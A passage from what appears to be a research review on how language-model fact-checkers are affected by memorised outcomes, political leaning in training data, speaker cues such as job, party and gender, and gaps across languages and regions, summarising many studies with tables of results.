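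A sudden jump in error at a model's cutoff date points to memorised outcomes, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Zhang and Stadie found such a jump for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. Researchers can also compare the model with a second one that did not see the outcomes, provided its knowledge fades in a similar way. With GPT-5 as the comparison, none of five models showed a significant benefit from memorisation, but the estimate for one of them became clearly larger when the comparison was the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. This is why GPT-2-XL is a doubtful control in the masking experiment, although that experiment compares two wordings instead of two periods.

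Their work gives some idea of how little memory it takes to affect a score. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same material, except that only one copy's documents stated how the questions had turned out. One such document per question improved the score slightly, and 64 improved it much more. Even a faint memory can matter when forecasts are scored by squared error. If a recalled outcome moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, the squared error falls by a share of 1 − (1 − w)², so moving halfway removes 75% of it. A verifier that has to choose between "true" and "false" can't move partway, but a faint memory can still tip a close decision.

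Conversely, a steady score before and after a model's training cutoff does not prove that the model has memorised nothing. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers of known date. Eight models did no worse on papers from after their cutoffs, and on average they did 2.2 points better. But when models had to fill in words removed from the abstracts of such papers, accuracy usually fell after the cutoff. The source material was the same, so whether the drop appeared depended on the form of the question.

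Their test with Wikipedia's lists of current events is closer to fact-checking. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 7.6 points lower after its cutoff when the questions used Wikipedia's wording, and 5.0 points lower when o4-mini had rephrased them. GPT-4's accuracy was 1.0 points lower after its cutoff with the original wording, but 2.8 points higher with the rephrased questions. Rephrasing seems to hide the phrases that trigger recall. o4-mini also wrote LiveFact's claims, so a future model may show no drop at its cutoff even if it was trained on the news behind them.

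A fact-check's publication date is a poor guide to what a model could know. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) compares fact-checking articles written by six models with the published ones. Some of the models' articles were suspiciously similar to the originals, even though the originals appeared after every model's cutoff. The claims in these articles were about older events or established policies, or a model could settle them by combining facts it already had.

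*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) checked this claim by claim. It selected eight events about which GPT-4o-mini reported no reliable knowledge, then asked the model to judge false claims about them and give its grounds. Of the 240 false claims in the final set, the model reported that general knowledge was enough to refute 122, such as a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips, and that it had no reliable basis for 108. A model's account of its own grounds may be wrong, but the microchip example is persuasive because people can doubt that claim without having read about this year's meeting in Davos. A good score on new false claims can therefore reflect sound background knowledge, or just a habit of rejecting whatever sounds strange.

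### Rejecting true claims because of old knowledge

A model's tendency to reject unfamiliar claims causes errors when the news is surprising but true. In the masking experiment, Qwen answered "false" to 92% of claims when masking hid whom they were about. A model has just as little to recall when a true claim concerns a new office-holder or an event last week, or worse, the claim contradicts something the model recalls well.

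*CANDY* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese misinformation, reports factual inconsistencies in 75% of answers about time-sensitive information, in samples of 200 items per model. A typical error was naming Joe Biden as the current president after he had left office. The models mostly failed to recognise that their knowledge was out of date, and only one, Yi-large, regularly mentioned its training cutoff. Supplying the date did not reliably help, because models sometimes relied on the fact that appeared most often in their training data rather than the date in the user's message.

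A verifier with retrieval may correct itself if it relies on the retrieved document over its memory. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) tests this with true claims from Wikipedia's "Current events" pages for 2024 and 2025, limited to events after the cutoff of every model in the study. For these claims, relying on memory always counts as a failure. Such a set can identify a verifier that rejects whatever it doesn't recognise, but a verifier that accepts everything would get a perfect score, so the test also needs false claims about the same events.

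The common convention of marking unsupported claims as refuted adds to the problem. In the first hours after an event there may be no reports, and a verifier that has learned this convention will label the first true accounts false. LiveFact's inference mode penalises that answer, because the correct label for an unreported event is "ambiguous" until evidence is available.

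## Political leaning and speaker cues learned in training

Training text contains opinions as well as facts, and it links certain kinds of people with certain kinds of statements. A verifier might therefore be stricter with one party's claims, or reject a claim from a cook that it would accept from an accountant. To trace such a bias to its source, researchers need to know what the training data contain, what the model learns from them and how that affects its verdicts. Most studies cover only one of these steps.

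### Political content in training data

Few developers publish their training data, so audits depend on open models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) samples English documents from the non-overlapping training sets of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. It excludes collections of code and mathematics.

Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and Gemma's label took precedence when their labels differed. "Neutral" covers both political documents with no clear leaning and documents unrelated to politics.

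| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pre-training, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pre-training, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Dolci SFT | Fine-tuning on example chats, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
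| Dolci DPO | Training on preferences, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The average ratio is 3.16 left-leaning documents to each right-leaning one. This average weights every dataset equally, although the pre-training sets are hundreds of times larger than the post-training sets. The four pre-training sets average about 2 to 1 and the two post-training sets about 5 to 1. Left- and right-leaning documents together make up, on average, 5.4% of the pre-training samples and 2.5% of the post-training samples.

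The classifier's errors make these ratios less certain. On 2,923 news articles with human labels, it identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so it may undercount left-leaning documents. It also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as political. Ordinary web pages are probably easier to recognise as neutral, but they make up about 95% of the data. If the classifier mislabelled 1% of the neutral documents in the chat dataset, those errors would outnumber the documents it labelled right-leaning there by more than two to one. A separate count, based on the known leaning of news websites, also showed more left-leaning than right-leaning material in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb.

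A left-leaning document can be true or false. Left-leaning documents also dealt more with minority rights and renewable energy, while right-leaning ones dealt more with taxation and gun laws. The audit therefore shows which opinions are most common in a model's training data, but not how the model will judge a factual claim.

### What the model absorbs

Ceron and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with 239 policy statements from European voting guides, using 72 wordings of each statement and 30 answers per wording. They grouped the statements into eight issues, such as migration and social welfare, and compared the answers with the documents on each issue:

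stance of the data = (S − O) / (S + O)

S is the number of documents that support a policy, and O is the number that oppose it. The correlation between the stances in the data and the model's stances averaged 0.88.

This result does not show that each model got its opinions from its own training data, because the stances in the four pre-training sets are so similar (their average correlation with one another is 0.96) that Falcon's answers would probably match Pythia's data about as well as Falcon's own. Each correlation also rests on only eight issues. Ceron and colleagues describe the result as an association rather than a causal effect.

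It is also unclear how much of the leaning comes from post-training. In OLMo 3, the base model (the model before post-training) already leaned the same way as the finished one. But *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) cites earlier research in which base models leaned further right and moved left after fine-tuning. Its own tests found a clear left-leaning bias in reward models, which score a language model's answers during preference training. The bias persisted even in reward models trained on statements verified as true, according to *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), so a leaning can evidently arise without anyone rewarding political opinions.

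In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish Republican from Democratic texts from the US Congress, using the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as it processed them. Given one text from each party, the classifier correctly identified which was which about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing the partisan part of that activity while the model was writing changed its output and sometimes reversed its stance.

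*The Neutral Mask* (2026) found that a similar intervention made a base model's text partisan but left its post-trained version's text balanced, even though the internal partisan score shifted equally in both. The two studies steered along different directions, which may explain why only one changed a post-trained model's text. Neither tested whether the intervention changes a model's verdict on a factual claim.

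### Partisan training and misinformation

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of how political leaning in training text affects a model and then its misinformation detection, though it used RoBERTa, a small model that is now old. The researchers continued RoBERTa's pre-training on left-leaning or right-leaning text from either news or Reddit. The collections were about the same size, and the researchers first removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful. They then fine-tuned every version on the same misinformation dataset, so that only the partisan text differed.

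The extra training changed the model's political leaning, though usually not by much. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). The effects on misinformation detection were also modest.

| Extra pre-training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.8% |
| Left-leaning news | 88.6% |
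| Left-leaning Reddit | 87.8% |
| Right-leaning news | 86.5% |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 86.0% |

The versions differed more in where they made their mistakes. Those trained on left-leaning text caught more misinformation from right-leaning outlets and less from left-leaning ones, and those trained on right-leaning text did the opposite. In one example, the left-trained models accepted a false item quoting Bernie Sanders on water prices in Flint but caught one about Donald Trump's claims of a crime epidemic, while the right-trained models did the reverse.

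The version trained on left-leaning news averaged 91% on five right-leaning outlets, including Fox and Breitbart, and 87% on five left-leaning ones, including CNN and the New York Times. This gap of 4 points is not itself the effect of training, because the right-leaning items may simply have been easier. The contrast with the right-trained versions is better evidence. Some outlets also had very few items. The score for National Review, 96.3%, is what 26 correct verdicts out of 27 would give, so a single error could move it by almost 4 points. (Feng and colleagues credit the dataset to Wang, but their 29,556 items are more than twice the number in LIAR.)

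Combining the partisan versions raised balanced accuracy to 90.9%, above any single version, which confirms that they made different mistakes.

Tests on newer models have mostly changed the prompt instead of the training text. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models ideological personas and found little change in overall scores. But on political content, the models judged attacks on their persona's side more harshly than attacks on its opponents, and larger models followed their persona's ideology more closely. The task was to detect harmful content, so the result may not apply to fact-checking.

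*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) comes closer to fact-checking, as it tests how models respond to false premises about German parties. A GPT model rejected false premises about the far-right AfD especially often, even when it had little knowledge of the subject. Where it had firm knowledge of the right answer, it rejected 57% of the false premises about the AfD and 52% of those about Die Linke, a party of the left. The rejection rate may therefore depend as much on a party's distance from the centre as on whether the party is left or right.

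### One claim, different posters

Retraining a large model on partisan text is expensive, but researchers can compare existing models before and after post-training. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) uses this comparison to test whether post-training makes models doubt people with lower-status jobs.

They turned PolitiFact claims into social-media posts and added a randomly generated account to each. Its short bio gave a job, an age, a place of origin and irrelevant details such as a star sign. One false post was about Connecticut's share of slot-machine revenue, and its author was a line cook, a warehouse lead, an accountant or a vice-president at a logistics company, depending on the version. The model had to answer "True" or "False", and the researchers read the probability it gave each word:

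p = P(False) / (P(True) + P(False))

job gap = probit(p) for lower-status posters − probit(p) for higher-status posters

The probit function converts a probability into a position on a bell curve. Near a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.01 on this scale is about 0.4 percentage points. A positive gap means the model rates lower-status posters as less credible.

The main test used 1,792 claims with the base and finished versions of six model families. Tülu-3 is a published post-training recipe that other developers can reuse.

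| Model | Post-training | Change in job gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta's | −0.002 |
| Tülu-3 70B, built on the same Llama base | Tülu-3 | +0.021 |
| OLMo-2 32B | Based on Tülu-3 | +0.023 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B | Their developers' own | +0.003 to +0.012 |

Only the two models trained with the Tülu-3 recipe showed a reliable increase, of 0.8 and 0.9 percentage points. The two models built on Llama provide the strongest evidence that the recipe matters, because they started from the same base and only one developed a bias against lower-status posters.

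The results for the other developers are less conclusive. Two of the remaining three families moved by +0.011 and +0.012, both within the 95% interval for Tülu-3 70B (0.007 to 0.036). Their post-training could have an effect half as large as Tülu-3 70B's that this test could not detect. AlDahoul and Zaki also set Gemma's result aside because, in one format, the model did not reliably show more doubt of posters with a record of false posts.

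In OLMo-2 32B, the effect appeared in three runs but shrank from 0.043 to 0.033 and then 0.023. The second run used new claims, while the third reused the claims from the first two with new accounts. The first value is about 1.7 percentage points, so the researchers' summary of "under one percentage point" fits only the latest run. The later figures are more trustworthy because an effect often looks largest in the study that discovers it. The effect also depends on where the job appears. When the job was on a profile card ("Occupation: Service worker") instead of in a bio, the effect was larger in Tülu-3 70B, at 0.032, and nearly absent in OLMo-2, at 0.001.

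### The reversal inside OLMo-2 32B

AlDahoul and Zaki tested whether post-training made OLMo-2 more sensitive to a poster's job or changed what the model infers from it. They used 400 new claims and compared versions of the same account that differed only in the job. The gap between higher- and lower-status posters was −0.009 in the base model, which slightly favored claims from lower-status posters, and +0.014 in the finished model.

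They then examined the residual stream, the list of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer and updates as it processes text. They took the model's activity just before it answered and averaged the difference between lower-status and higher-status posters to get a "status direction". They added this direction to the model's activity on other claims and measured how the answer changed.

A push towards lower status in the deeper layers of the base model made "true" more likely, while the same kind of push in the finished model made "false" more likely. The effects were −0.010 and +0.012, close to the job gaps. Pushes in random directions had much smaller effects.

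A simple classifier could read the poster's job from the model's internal activity almost perfectly at every stage of training, so the model had not become better at detecting jobs. The status direction also stayed largely the same, but its relation to the direction that separates false claims from true ones changed. In the base model, the two directions pointed slightly away from each other, with a cosine of −0.24 (0 would mean unrelated, and −1 exactly opposite). This opposition disappeared during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example chats, and the job gap had already turned positive by the end of that stage.

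AlDahoul and Zaki first saw this pattern in an exploratory run whose planned test had narrowly failed, so they fixed their predictions in advance and repeated the experiment on the 400 new claims. Every prediction held. Adding the status direction can produce a gap of the right size, but they have not yet tested whether removing it closes the gap, so its role is not fully proven and other parts of the model could contribute too.

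The change in the model's judgements is well documented, but its cause in the training data is still unknown. The fine-tuning set contains 866,138 conversations, and lower-status jobs appear in only 0.4% of the users' messages. The researchers found just 57 cases in which a claim was attributed to someone with such a job, and they found no source that paired these jobs with doubtful replies. The audit by Ceron and colleagues documents training data but includes no verdicts.

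At every stage of training, the poster's job changed the final "true" or "false" verdict in about 2% of pairs. In the base model, these differences favoured lower-status posters by 0.9 percentage points overall. After post-training they almost cancelled out, at 0.1 points. The finished model's verdicts were therefore slightly more even across jobs than the base model's, even though its probabilities leaned against lower-status posters.

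### Seven commercial models and three auditing errors

On 10 October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki tested seven commercial models on 800 of these claims. Probabilities are not available for six of the models, so the researchers asked for a rating from 0 (certainly true) to 100 (certainly false).

| Model | Lower-status minus higher-status rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.14 | −0.42 to +0.14 |
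| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.12 | −0.36 to +0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.62 | −0.95 to −0.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.71 | −1.45 to −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.20 | −0.67 to +0.28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.08 | −0.44 to +0.60 |

None of the seven models showed more doubt about lower-status posters than higher-status ones. GPT-4o's probabilities slightly favoured lower-status posters, with a gap of −0.024. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a reliable difference after correction for testing seven models, and it also favoured lower-status posters.

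The finished OLMo-2 had a gap of about 0.6 percentage points. If a rating point is worth roughly a percentage point, the test was precise enough to exclude a gap that large for every model except Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models also gave higher ratings, by 1.3 to 7.0 points, when the account had two earlier posts rated false, so they did use information about the account. The one-word verdicts are less useful because those of Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed even with that record of false posts, so the lack of a job effect in them means little.

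AlDahoul and Zaki also describe three errors that misled them earlier in the project. One was rescaling the bias. Because post-training makes a model better at separating true from false claims, they had multiplied the base model's gap by about 2.5 before subtracting it from the post-trained model's gap. For a 7B model, this produced an apparent increase in doubt of 0.069, although the gap had changed by only 0.011. Those figures imply a gap of about −0.04 before post-training and −0.03 after it. The model favoured lower-status posters both times, and the rescaling alone made this bias appear to have reversed.

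Another error was to ignore drift in how models react to irrelevant cues. Post-training changed one model's reaction to an emoji showing the poster's favourite colour by as much as 0.029, more than the job effect in either Tülu-3 model. A job effect now counts only if it exceeds the changes for colours, star signs, seasons and pets.

They had also trusted results from models that could not do the task. Five of the 11 models they tried failed a basic check. Some could barely tell true claims from false ones, and one put no more than 3% of its probability on the words "true" and "false" after post-training. All five still produced numbers that looked like plausible biases.

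### Party, nationality and gender

AlDahoul and Zaki ran a smaller test of party on 552 politically neutral claims, with "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican" in the bio. Post-training shifted Llama 3.1 70B towards doubting Republicans more, by 0.021. Tülu-3 70B shifted the same way by 0.064, which is about 2.6 percentage points and three times its job effect. OLMo-2 32B shifted by 0.024 in the other direction. The recipe shared by Tülu-3 and OLMo-2 had the same job effect in both models but opposite party effects.

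*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on PolitiFact statements with and without the speaker's real party. When given the party, GPT-3.5 became less accurate on Republican statements, falling from 66% to 59%, but lost less than 2 points on Democratic ones. GPT-4 improved slightly on both. Llama 2 70B, which the researchers highlight, refused to answer nearly all the prompts that included the party. It scored 57% on the Republican statements it did answer and 74% on the Democratic ones, of which there were only 23.

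Party labels also affect how models classify a statement's tone. In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers used language models to repeat an experiment in which people had classified political statements as positive, negative or neutral. The models used the party label in their judgements, as people do, but people were biased only on statements from extreme parties.

Germani and Spitale had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 short texts on social and political topics, attributing the texts to nobody, to another model or to a person from a particular country. When no author was named, agreement was generally above 90%. All four models agreed less when the author was given as "a person from China". The drop was largest for DeepSeek's model, whose average agreement fell by 6% over all topics and by 24% on international politics.

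The model gave a text in favour of Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author would be expected to support Beijing's position. This suggests that the model was scoring whether the opinion suited the author, not whether a factual claim was true. The effect varied by topic. On the war in Gaza, the same model gave slightly higher agreement scores to texts attributed to Chinese authors.

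*Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) tested whether the gender of a speaker's job title affects a model's verdict. It gave six models 8,243 statements from the LIAR dataset with the title in neutral, male and female forms, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman". Switching between the male and female forms changed 6.5% to 23.6% of the verdicts, depending on the model.

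Much of this may be chance. The models picked their answers partly at random, as they do by default, so some verdicts would change even if the prompt stayed the same. If a model had an 86% chance of giving one answer and a 14% chance of giving the other on every claim, two runs of an identical prompt would disagree 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Chalehchaleh and colleagues ran every prompt five times but do not report how often identical prompts disagreed. When AlDahoul and Zaki accidentally submitted their Claude prompts twice, 3 to 4% of the verdicts changed.

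The net difference is more informative than the share of changed verdicts, because random changes cancel out. Llama 3.2 3B changed 23.6% of its verdicts, but its rate of "false" verdicts was only 2.2 percentage points higher when the speaker was male. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B also had a higher rate for men, by 2.3 points, while Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B had a higher rate for women, by less than 1 point. GPT-4.1 mini showed no significant difference. Some of the titles, such as "Former Female President", which describes nobody in US history, are also odd enough to affect the verdict for reasons other than gender.

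### Unequal verdicts and unequal errors

A verifier can call more Republican than Democratic statements false without being biased. In the set Jeoung and colleagues used, PolitiFact had rated 1,299 of 2,107 Republican statements false (62%) and 633 of 1,440 Democratic ones (44%). A verifier that matched every rating would show the same 18-point gap.

Chalehchaleh and colleagues use two standard measures that keep these findings apart. For two groups of speakers, A and B:

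verdict gap = P(verdict "false" | A) − P(verdict "false" | B)

error gap = P(verdict "false" | true claim, A) − P(verdict "false" | true claim, B)

Demographic parity requires the verdict gap to be zero. Equalized odds requires the error gap to be zero and the verifier to catch the same share of false claims in both groups. When the groups differ in the share of their claims that are false, an accurate verifier cannot satisfy demographic parity. To do so in this set, it would have to either accept about 373 false Republican statements as true, bringing the Republican rate down to 44%, or reject about 255 true Democratic statements, bringing the Democratic rate up to 62%.

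Accuracy by party cannot show whether GPT-4 treated Democratic and Republican statements equally. Given only the statement, GPT-4 was 63% accurate on Democratic statements and 71% accurate on Republican ones. A verifier that correctly accepted 45% of true statements and caught 87% of false ones, regardless of party, would produce the same two figures, because more of the Republican statements are false and it is better at recognising false statements. Testing for equal treatment requires separate error rates for true and false statements from each party.

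The two measures also need different evidence. Anyone can calculate a verdict gap from the verdicts and the speakers' parties, but interpreting it requires knowing how many of each party's claims in that pool are actually false. The same applies to counts of "false" verdicts on partisan posts on X. An error gap requires a correct label for each claim, from a source that is equally strict with both groups. If PolitiFact were harder on one party, a verifier that copied its ratings would appear to have no error gap. PolitiFact's editors also choose which statements to rate, so the shares of 62% and 44% do not measure how often each party's politicians say false things.

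Experiments that change only the speaker avoid part of this problem. If verdicts on the same claim differ consistently, the speaker affects the verdict, even if nobody knows whether the claim is true. Researchers need the correct label only to tell which verdict was wrong. But the claim must mean the same thing whoever makes it. One of the LIAR statements in the gender experiment was "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled", which may be true of one speaker and false of another. AlDahoul and Zaki excluded first-person claims.

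For the news detectors in *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven and colleagues measured unequal errors by comparing each political group with all publishers that had the same reliability label:

excess error = (error rate for this leaning and label) / (error rate for this label) − 1

A value of 0.5 would mean 50% more errors than usual for publishers with that label. Errors were more frequent for publishers with more extreme leanings. Because publishers are compared only with others that have the same label, one side having more unreliable publishers can't alone explain the result. The labels rate whole publishers, so the measure can't show whether verdicts on individual claims are fair.

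## Languages, regions and facts with little training data

A verifier can treat every speaker alike and still make more mistakes on some people's claims because it has learned less about their language or region. Suppose someone asks in Romanian whether a small town's hospital has closed, and the verifier gives the wrong verdict. It may have a weak command of Romanian, it may process Romanian well but have learned almost nothing about the town, or its search may not reach the local newspaper that published the only report. These problems often occur together, so a low score on Romanian claims isn't enough to identify the cause.

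Each cause needs its own comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Weak command of the language | The same claims in several languages |
| Little memory of a region's facts | Claims about several regions, all in one language and without evidence |
| Scarce evidence | The same claims, first with a search and then with the right document supplied |

The comparison between regions is the least conclusive, because each region is tested on different claims and some may be harder to check. Per-language scores for chatbots with web search combine the effects of all three causes.

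### The same claims in eight languages

In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on the same 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They scored each claim by how much more likely the model was to output the word "true" than "false". They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a true claim scores higher than a false one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

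Every model scored higher in English, by 0.046 on average. The gaps for the two smallest models were 0.116 and 0.130, and Llama 3B scored 0.857 in English but 0.523 in Arabic.

Ahmad and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to find out whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. For Llama 3B in Arabic, the classifier scored 0.871, so the model held far more information about the claims than its answers showed. Across all models, they attribute 0.026 of the gap to weaker internal information outside English and 0.021 to poorer use of that information in the answer.

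Their remedy shifts and rotates the model's internal activity so that it lines up with the activity for the same claims in English. In their example, the model's output step uses only the first coordinate, which in English is 2 for true claims and −2 for false ones. In Arabic, the true claims are at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and the false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3), so the first coordinate doesn't separate them. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), and rotating the points 90 degrees clockwise gives the true claims a first coordinate of 2 and the false ones −2.

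The researchers fitted this correction on half of the claims and tested it on the rest, where it closed 75% of the gap and raised Llama 3B's Arabic score to 0.841. They attribute only about 45% of the gap to poor use of information, so the correction closed more than that share. On Mistral 7B, the Portuguese score rose from 0.646 to 0.896, above the English score of 0.834. Some of the gain may have little to do with language, because the researchers used labelled claims to choose which layers to correct and did no such tuning for English. But the correction did worse when they deliberately mismatched the English and foreign claims, so the alignment between languages does matter.

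All eight languages have plenty of written text. The problem is probably worse for languages with very little text, according to *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026). A verifier can't make good use of evidence in a language it struggles with. On the paper's test of linguistic ability, where guessing scores 50%, every model family scored between 60% and 69% in the least-resourced languages, while Gemma 4 31B reached 98.9% in the best-resourced ones.

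### Statements from six regions

*Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024), an early test of regional knowledge, kept the language constant by using 600 English statements, 100 from each of six regions. Half are false and come from the news agency AFP's fact-checking service, and half are true and come from leading newspapers in each region. The main regional results cover the 300 statements from before the models' training cutoff in September 2021.

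Across two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, accuracy averaged 79% for what the researchers call the Global North (North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific) and 65% for what they call the Global South (Africa, Latin America and the Middle East). The gap was between 11 and 17 points in all four versions. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 96% right for North America and 64% for Africa, though each figure is based on only about 50 statements.

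These scores count "unclear" as wrong, which affects comparisons between models. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82% to 75% between March and June 2023, mostly because the later version marked 42 true statements "unclear", up from 9. Mirza and colleagues advise against forcing a model to choose between "true" and "false", but their evidence is weak because they compared forced verdicts on statements the models had marked "unclear" with free verdicts on statements the models had marked "true" or "false".

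*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on all 600 statements, after replacing 48 whose articles were missing or too short. Each model judged the statements from memory, then with a tool for looking up Wikipedia pages, and then with the correct article in the prompt.

| Model | Region | Memory only | Wikipedia search | Correct article |
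|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Global North | 74.7% | 42.3% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | Global South | 55.3% | 23.3% | 97.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Global North | 92.0% | 63.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Global South | 77.7% | 34.0% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Global North | 89.0% | 88.3% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Global South | 75.3% | 72.0% | 98.3% |

When given the correct article, every model scored at least 97% in every region. When the models answered from memory, the gap between regions was large. Adding Wikipedia doubled the gap for Claude, widened it slightly for Llama and left it about the same for GPT-4o. All three models gave fewer wrong verdicts with Wikipedia than from memory (7 instead of 26 for GPT-4o, 24 instead of 42 for Claude and 95 instead of 100 for Llama). Their scores still fell because, according to the published counts, they gave a verdict less often. Coelho and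 colleagues point out that GPT-4o and Claude did worse with Wikipedia than random guessing would.

| Model | Gave a verdict, memory only | Correct when it did | Gave a verdict, Wikipedia search | Correct when it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 94% | 34% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 92% | 53% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 83% | 96% | 84% |

GPT-4o and Claude apparently answered "unclear" because their searches had failed, even for statements they had judged correctly from memory. For example, when checking quotations in which Vladimir Putin supposedly criticised rich Africans, GPT-4o requested the sections "Controversies" and "Racism and xenophobia" of his Wikipedia page, neither of which exists. Encyclopedias seldom mention viral fabrications, and Wikipedia probably also covers fewer of the people and events in African claims.

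The near-perfect scores in the last column of the first table are also easier to achieve than they look. The correct article for a false statement is AFP's own fact-check, which states the verdict, and for a true statement it is the news story that contains the statement. The scores show that the models can understand statements about Africa, but not that they could weigh ordinary evidence about those statements equally well.

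Published fact-checks are unevenly distributed across languages and organisations. *Community Notes* (2025) reports that of 185 organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, 59 publish mainly in English, while 24 languages have only one organisation each. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a collection of fact-checks in 78 languages from 454 organisations, eight of which supplied 73% of the collection.

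Training data covers some regions less than others. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, speech and video datasets in which material from South America made up less than 0.2% on average. It also cites tests in which models made more errors about poorer countries and recalled events in the United States better than events in France or Brazil.

By contrast, *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) found that four open models invented figures about AI policy and capacity more often for countries in the Global North. The paper suggests that its scoring rule, which accepts answers within 10% of the true value, favours countries with small values. That is doubtful, because 10% of a small number leaves less room for error (for a country with five patents, only an answer of exactly five is accepted). The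 paper also suggests, more plausibly, that the countries and indicators with verified values may not be representative, so the result doesn't show that the models are generally more accurate about poorer countries.

### 61,514 claims in 30 languages

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims that fact-checkers had rated between 2007 and 2024. The models worked from memory and could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". The last column below multiplies the share of claims that received a verdict by the accuracy of those verdicts.

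| Model | No verdict | Accuracy of its verdicts | Correct verdicts, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6% | 69.4% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 34% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate when it gave a verdict, but GPT-3.5 judged far more claims correctly in total. Which model is better depends on the use. A newsroom can pass undecided claims to a person, but a chatbot user who gets no verdict may believe the claim.

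A model is sometimes right to decline to give a verdict. One item in the dataset is an Italian headline that translates as "How much Italy and Europe spend on immigration". The headline makes no claim, but it is labeled "mostly true". All five models gave no verdict, which the scoring counts as a refusal.

The detailed error rates are for GPT-3.5. By language, they ranged from 12.5% in Dutch and 17.1% in German to 41.9% in Polish, 46% in Arabic and 49.9% in Serbian. By topic, they ranged from 21.9% for health and pandemics to 37.1% for economy and environment. The error rate was 41.2% for claims stated as facts, about twice the 21.3% for claims expressed as opinions.

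These figures don't isolate the effect of language, since each language has different claims from different fact-checkers. Polish and Dutch both have a lot of text online, so the 29-point difference between them probably has other causes. One possible cause is label shift, because a model that tends to answer "false" does worse where fact-checkers also confirm many politicians' statistics. For older Serbian claims about the economy and environment that were stated as facts, GPT-3.5 was wrong 67.6% of the time. A model that guessed at random would be wrong about half the time, so an error rate this high suggests that GPT-3.5 systematically favoured one answer.

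The labels for facts and opinions also need caution, since GPT-3.5 assigned them. One German claim it labelled an opinion is that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and therefore came from a laboratory. If many of the "opinions" are conspiracy theories like this one, they may be easier to judge because they sound false.

### Damaged evidence in four languages

The studies so far gave models no evidence, Wikipedia or a perfect article. Evidence from the web is often incomplete or wrong, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested whether such evidence does more harm in some languages than in others.

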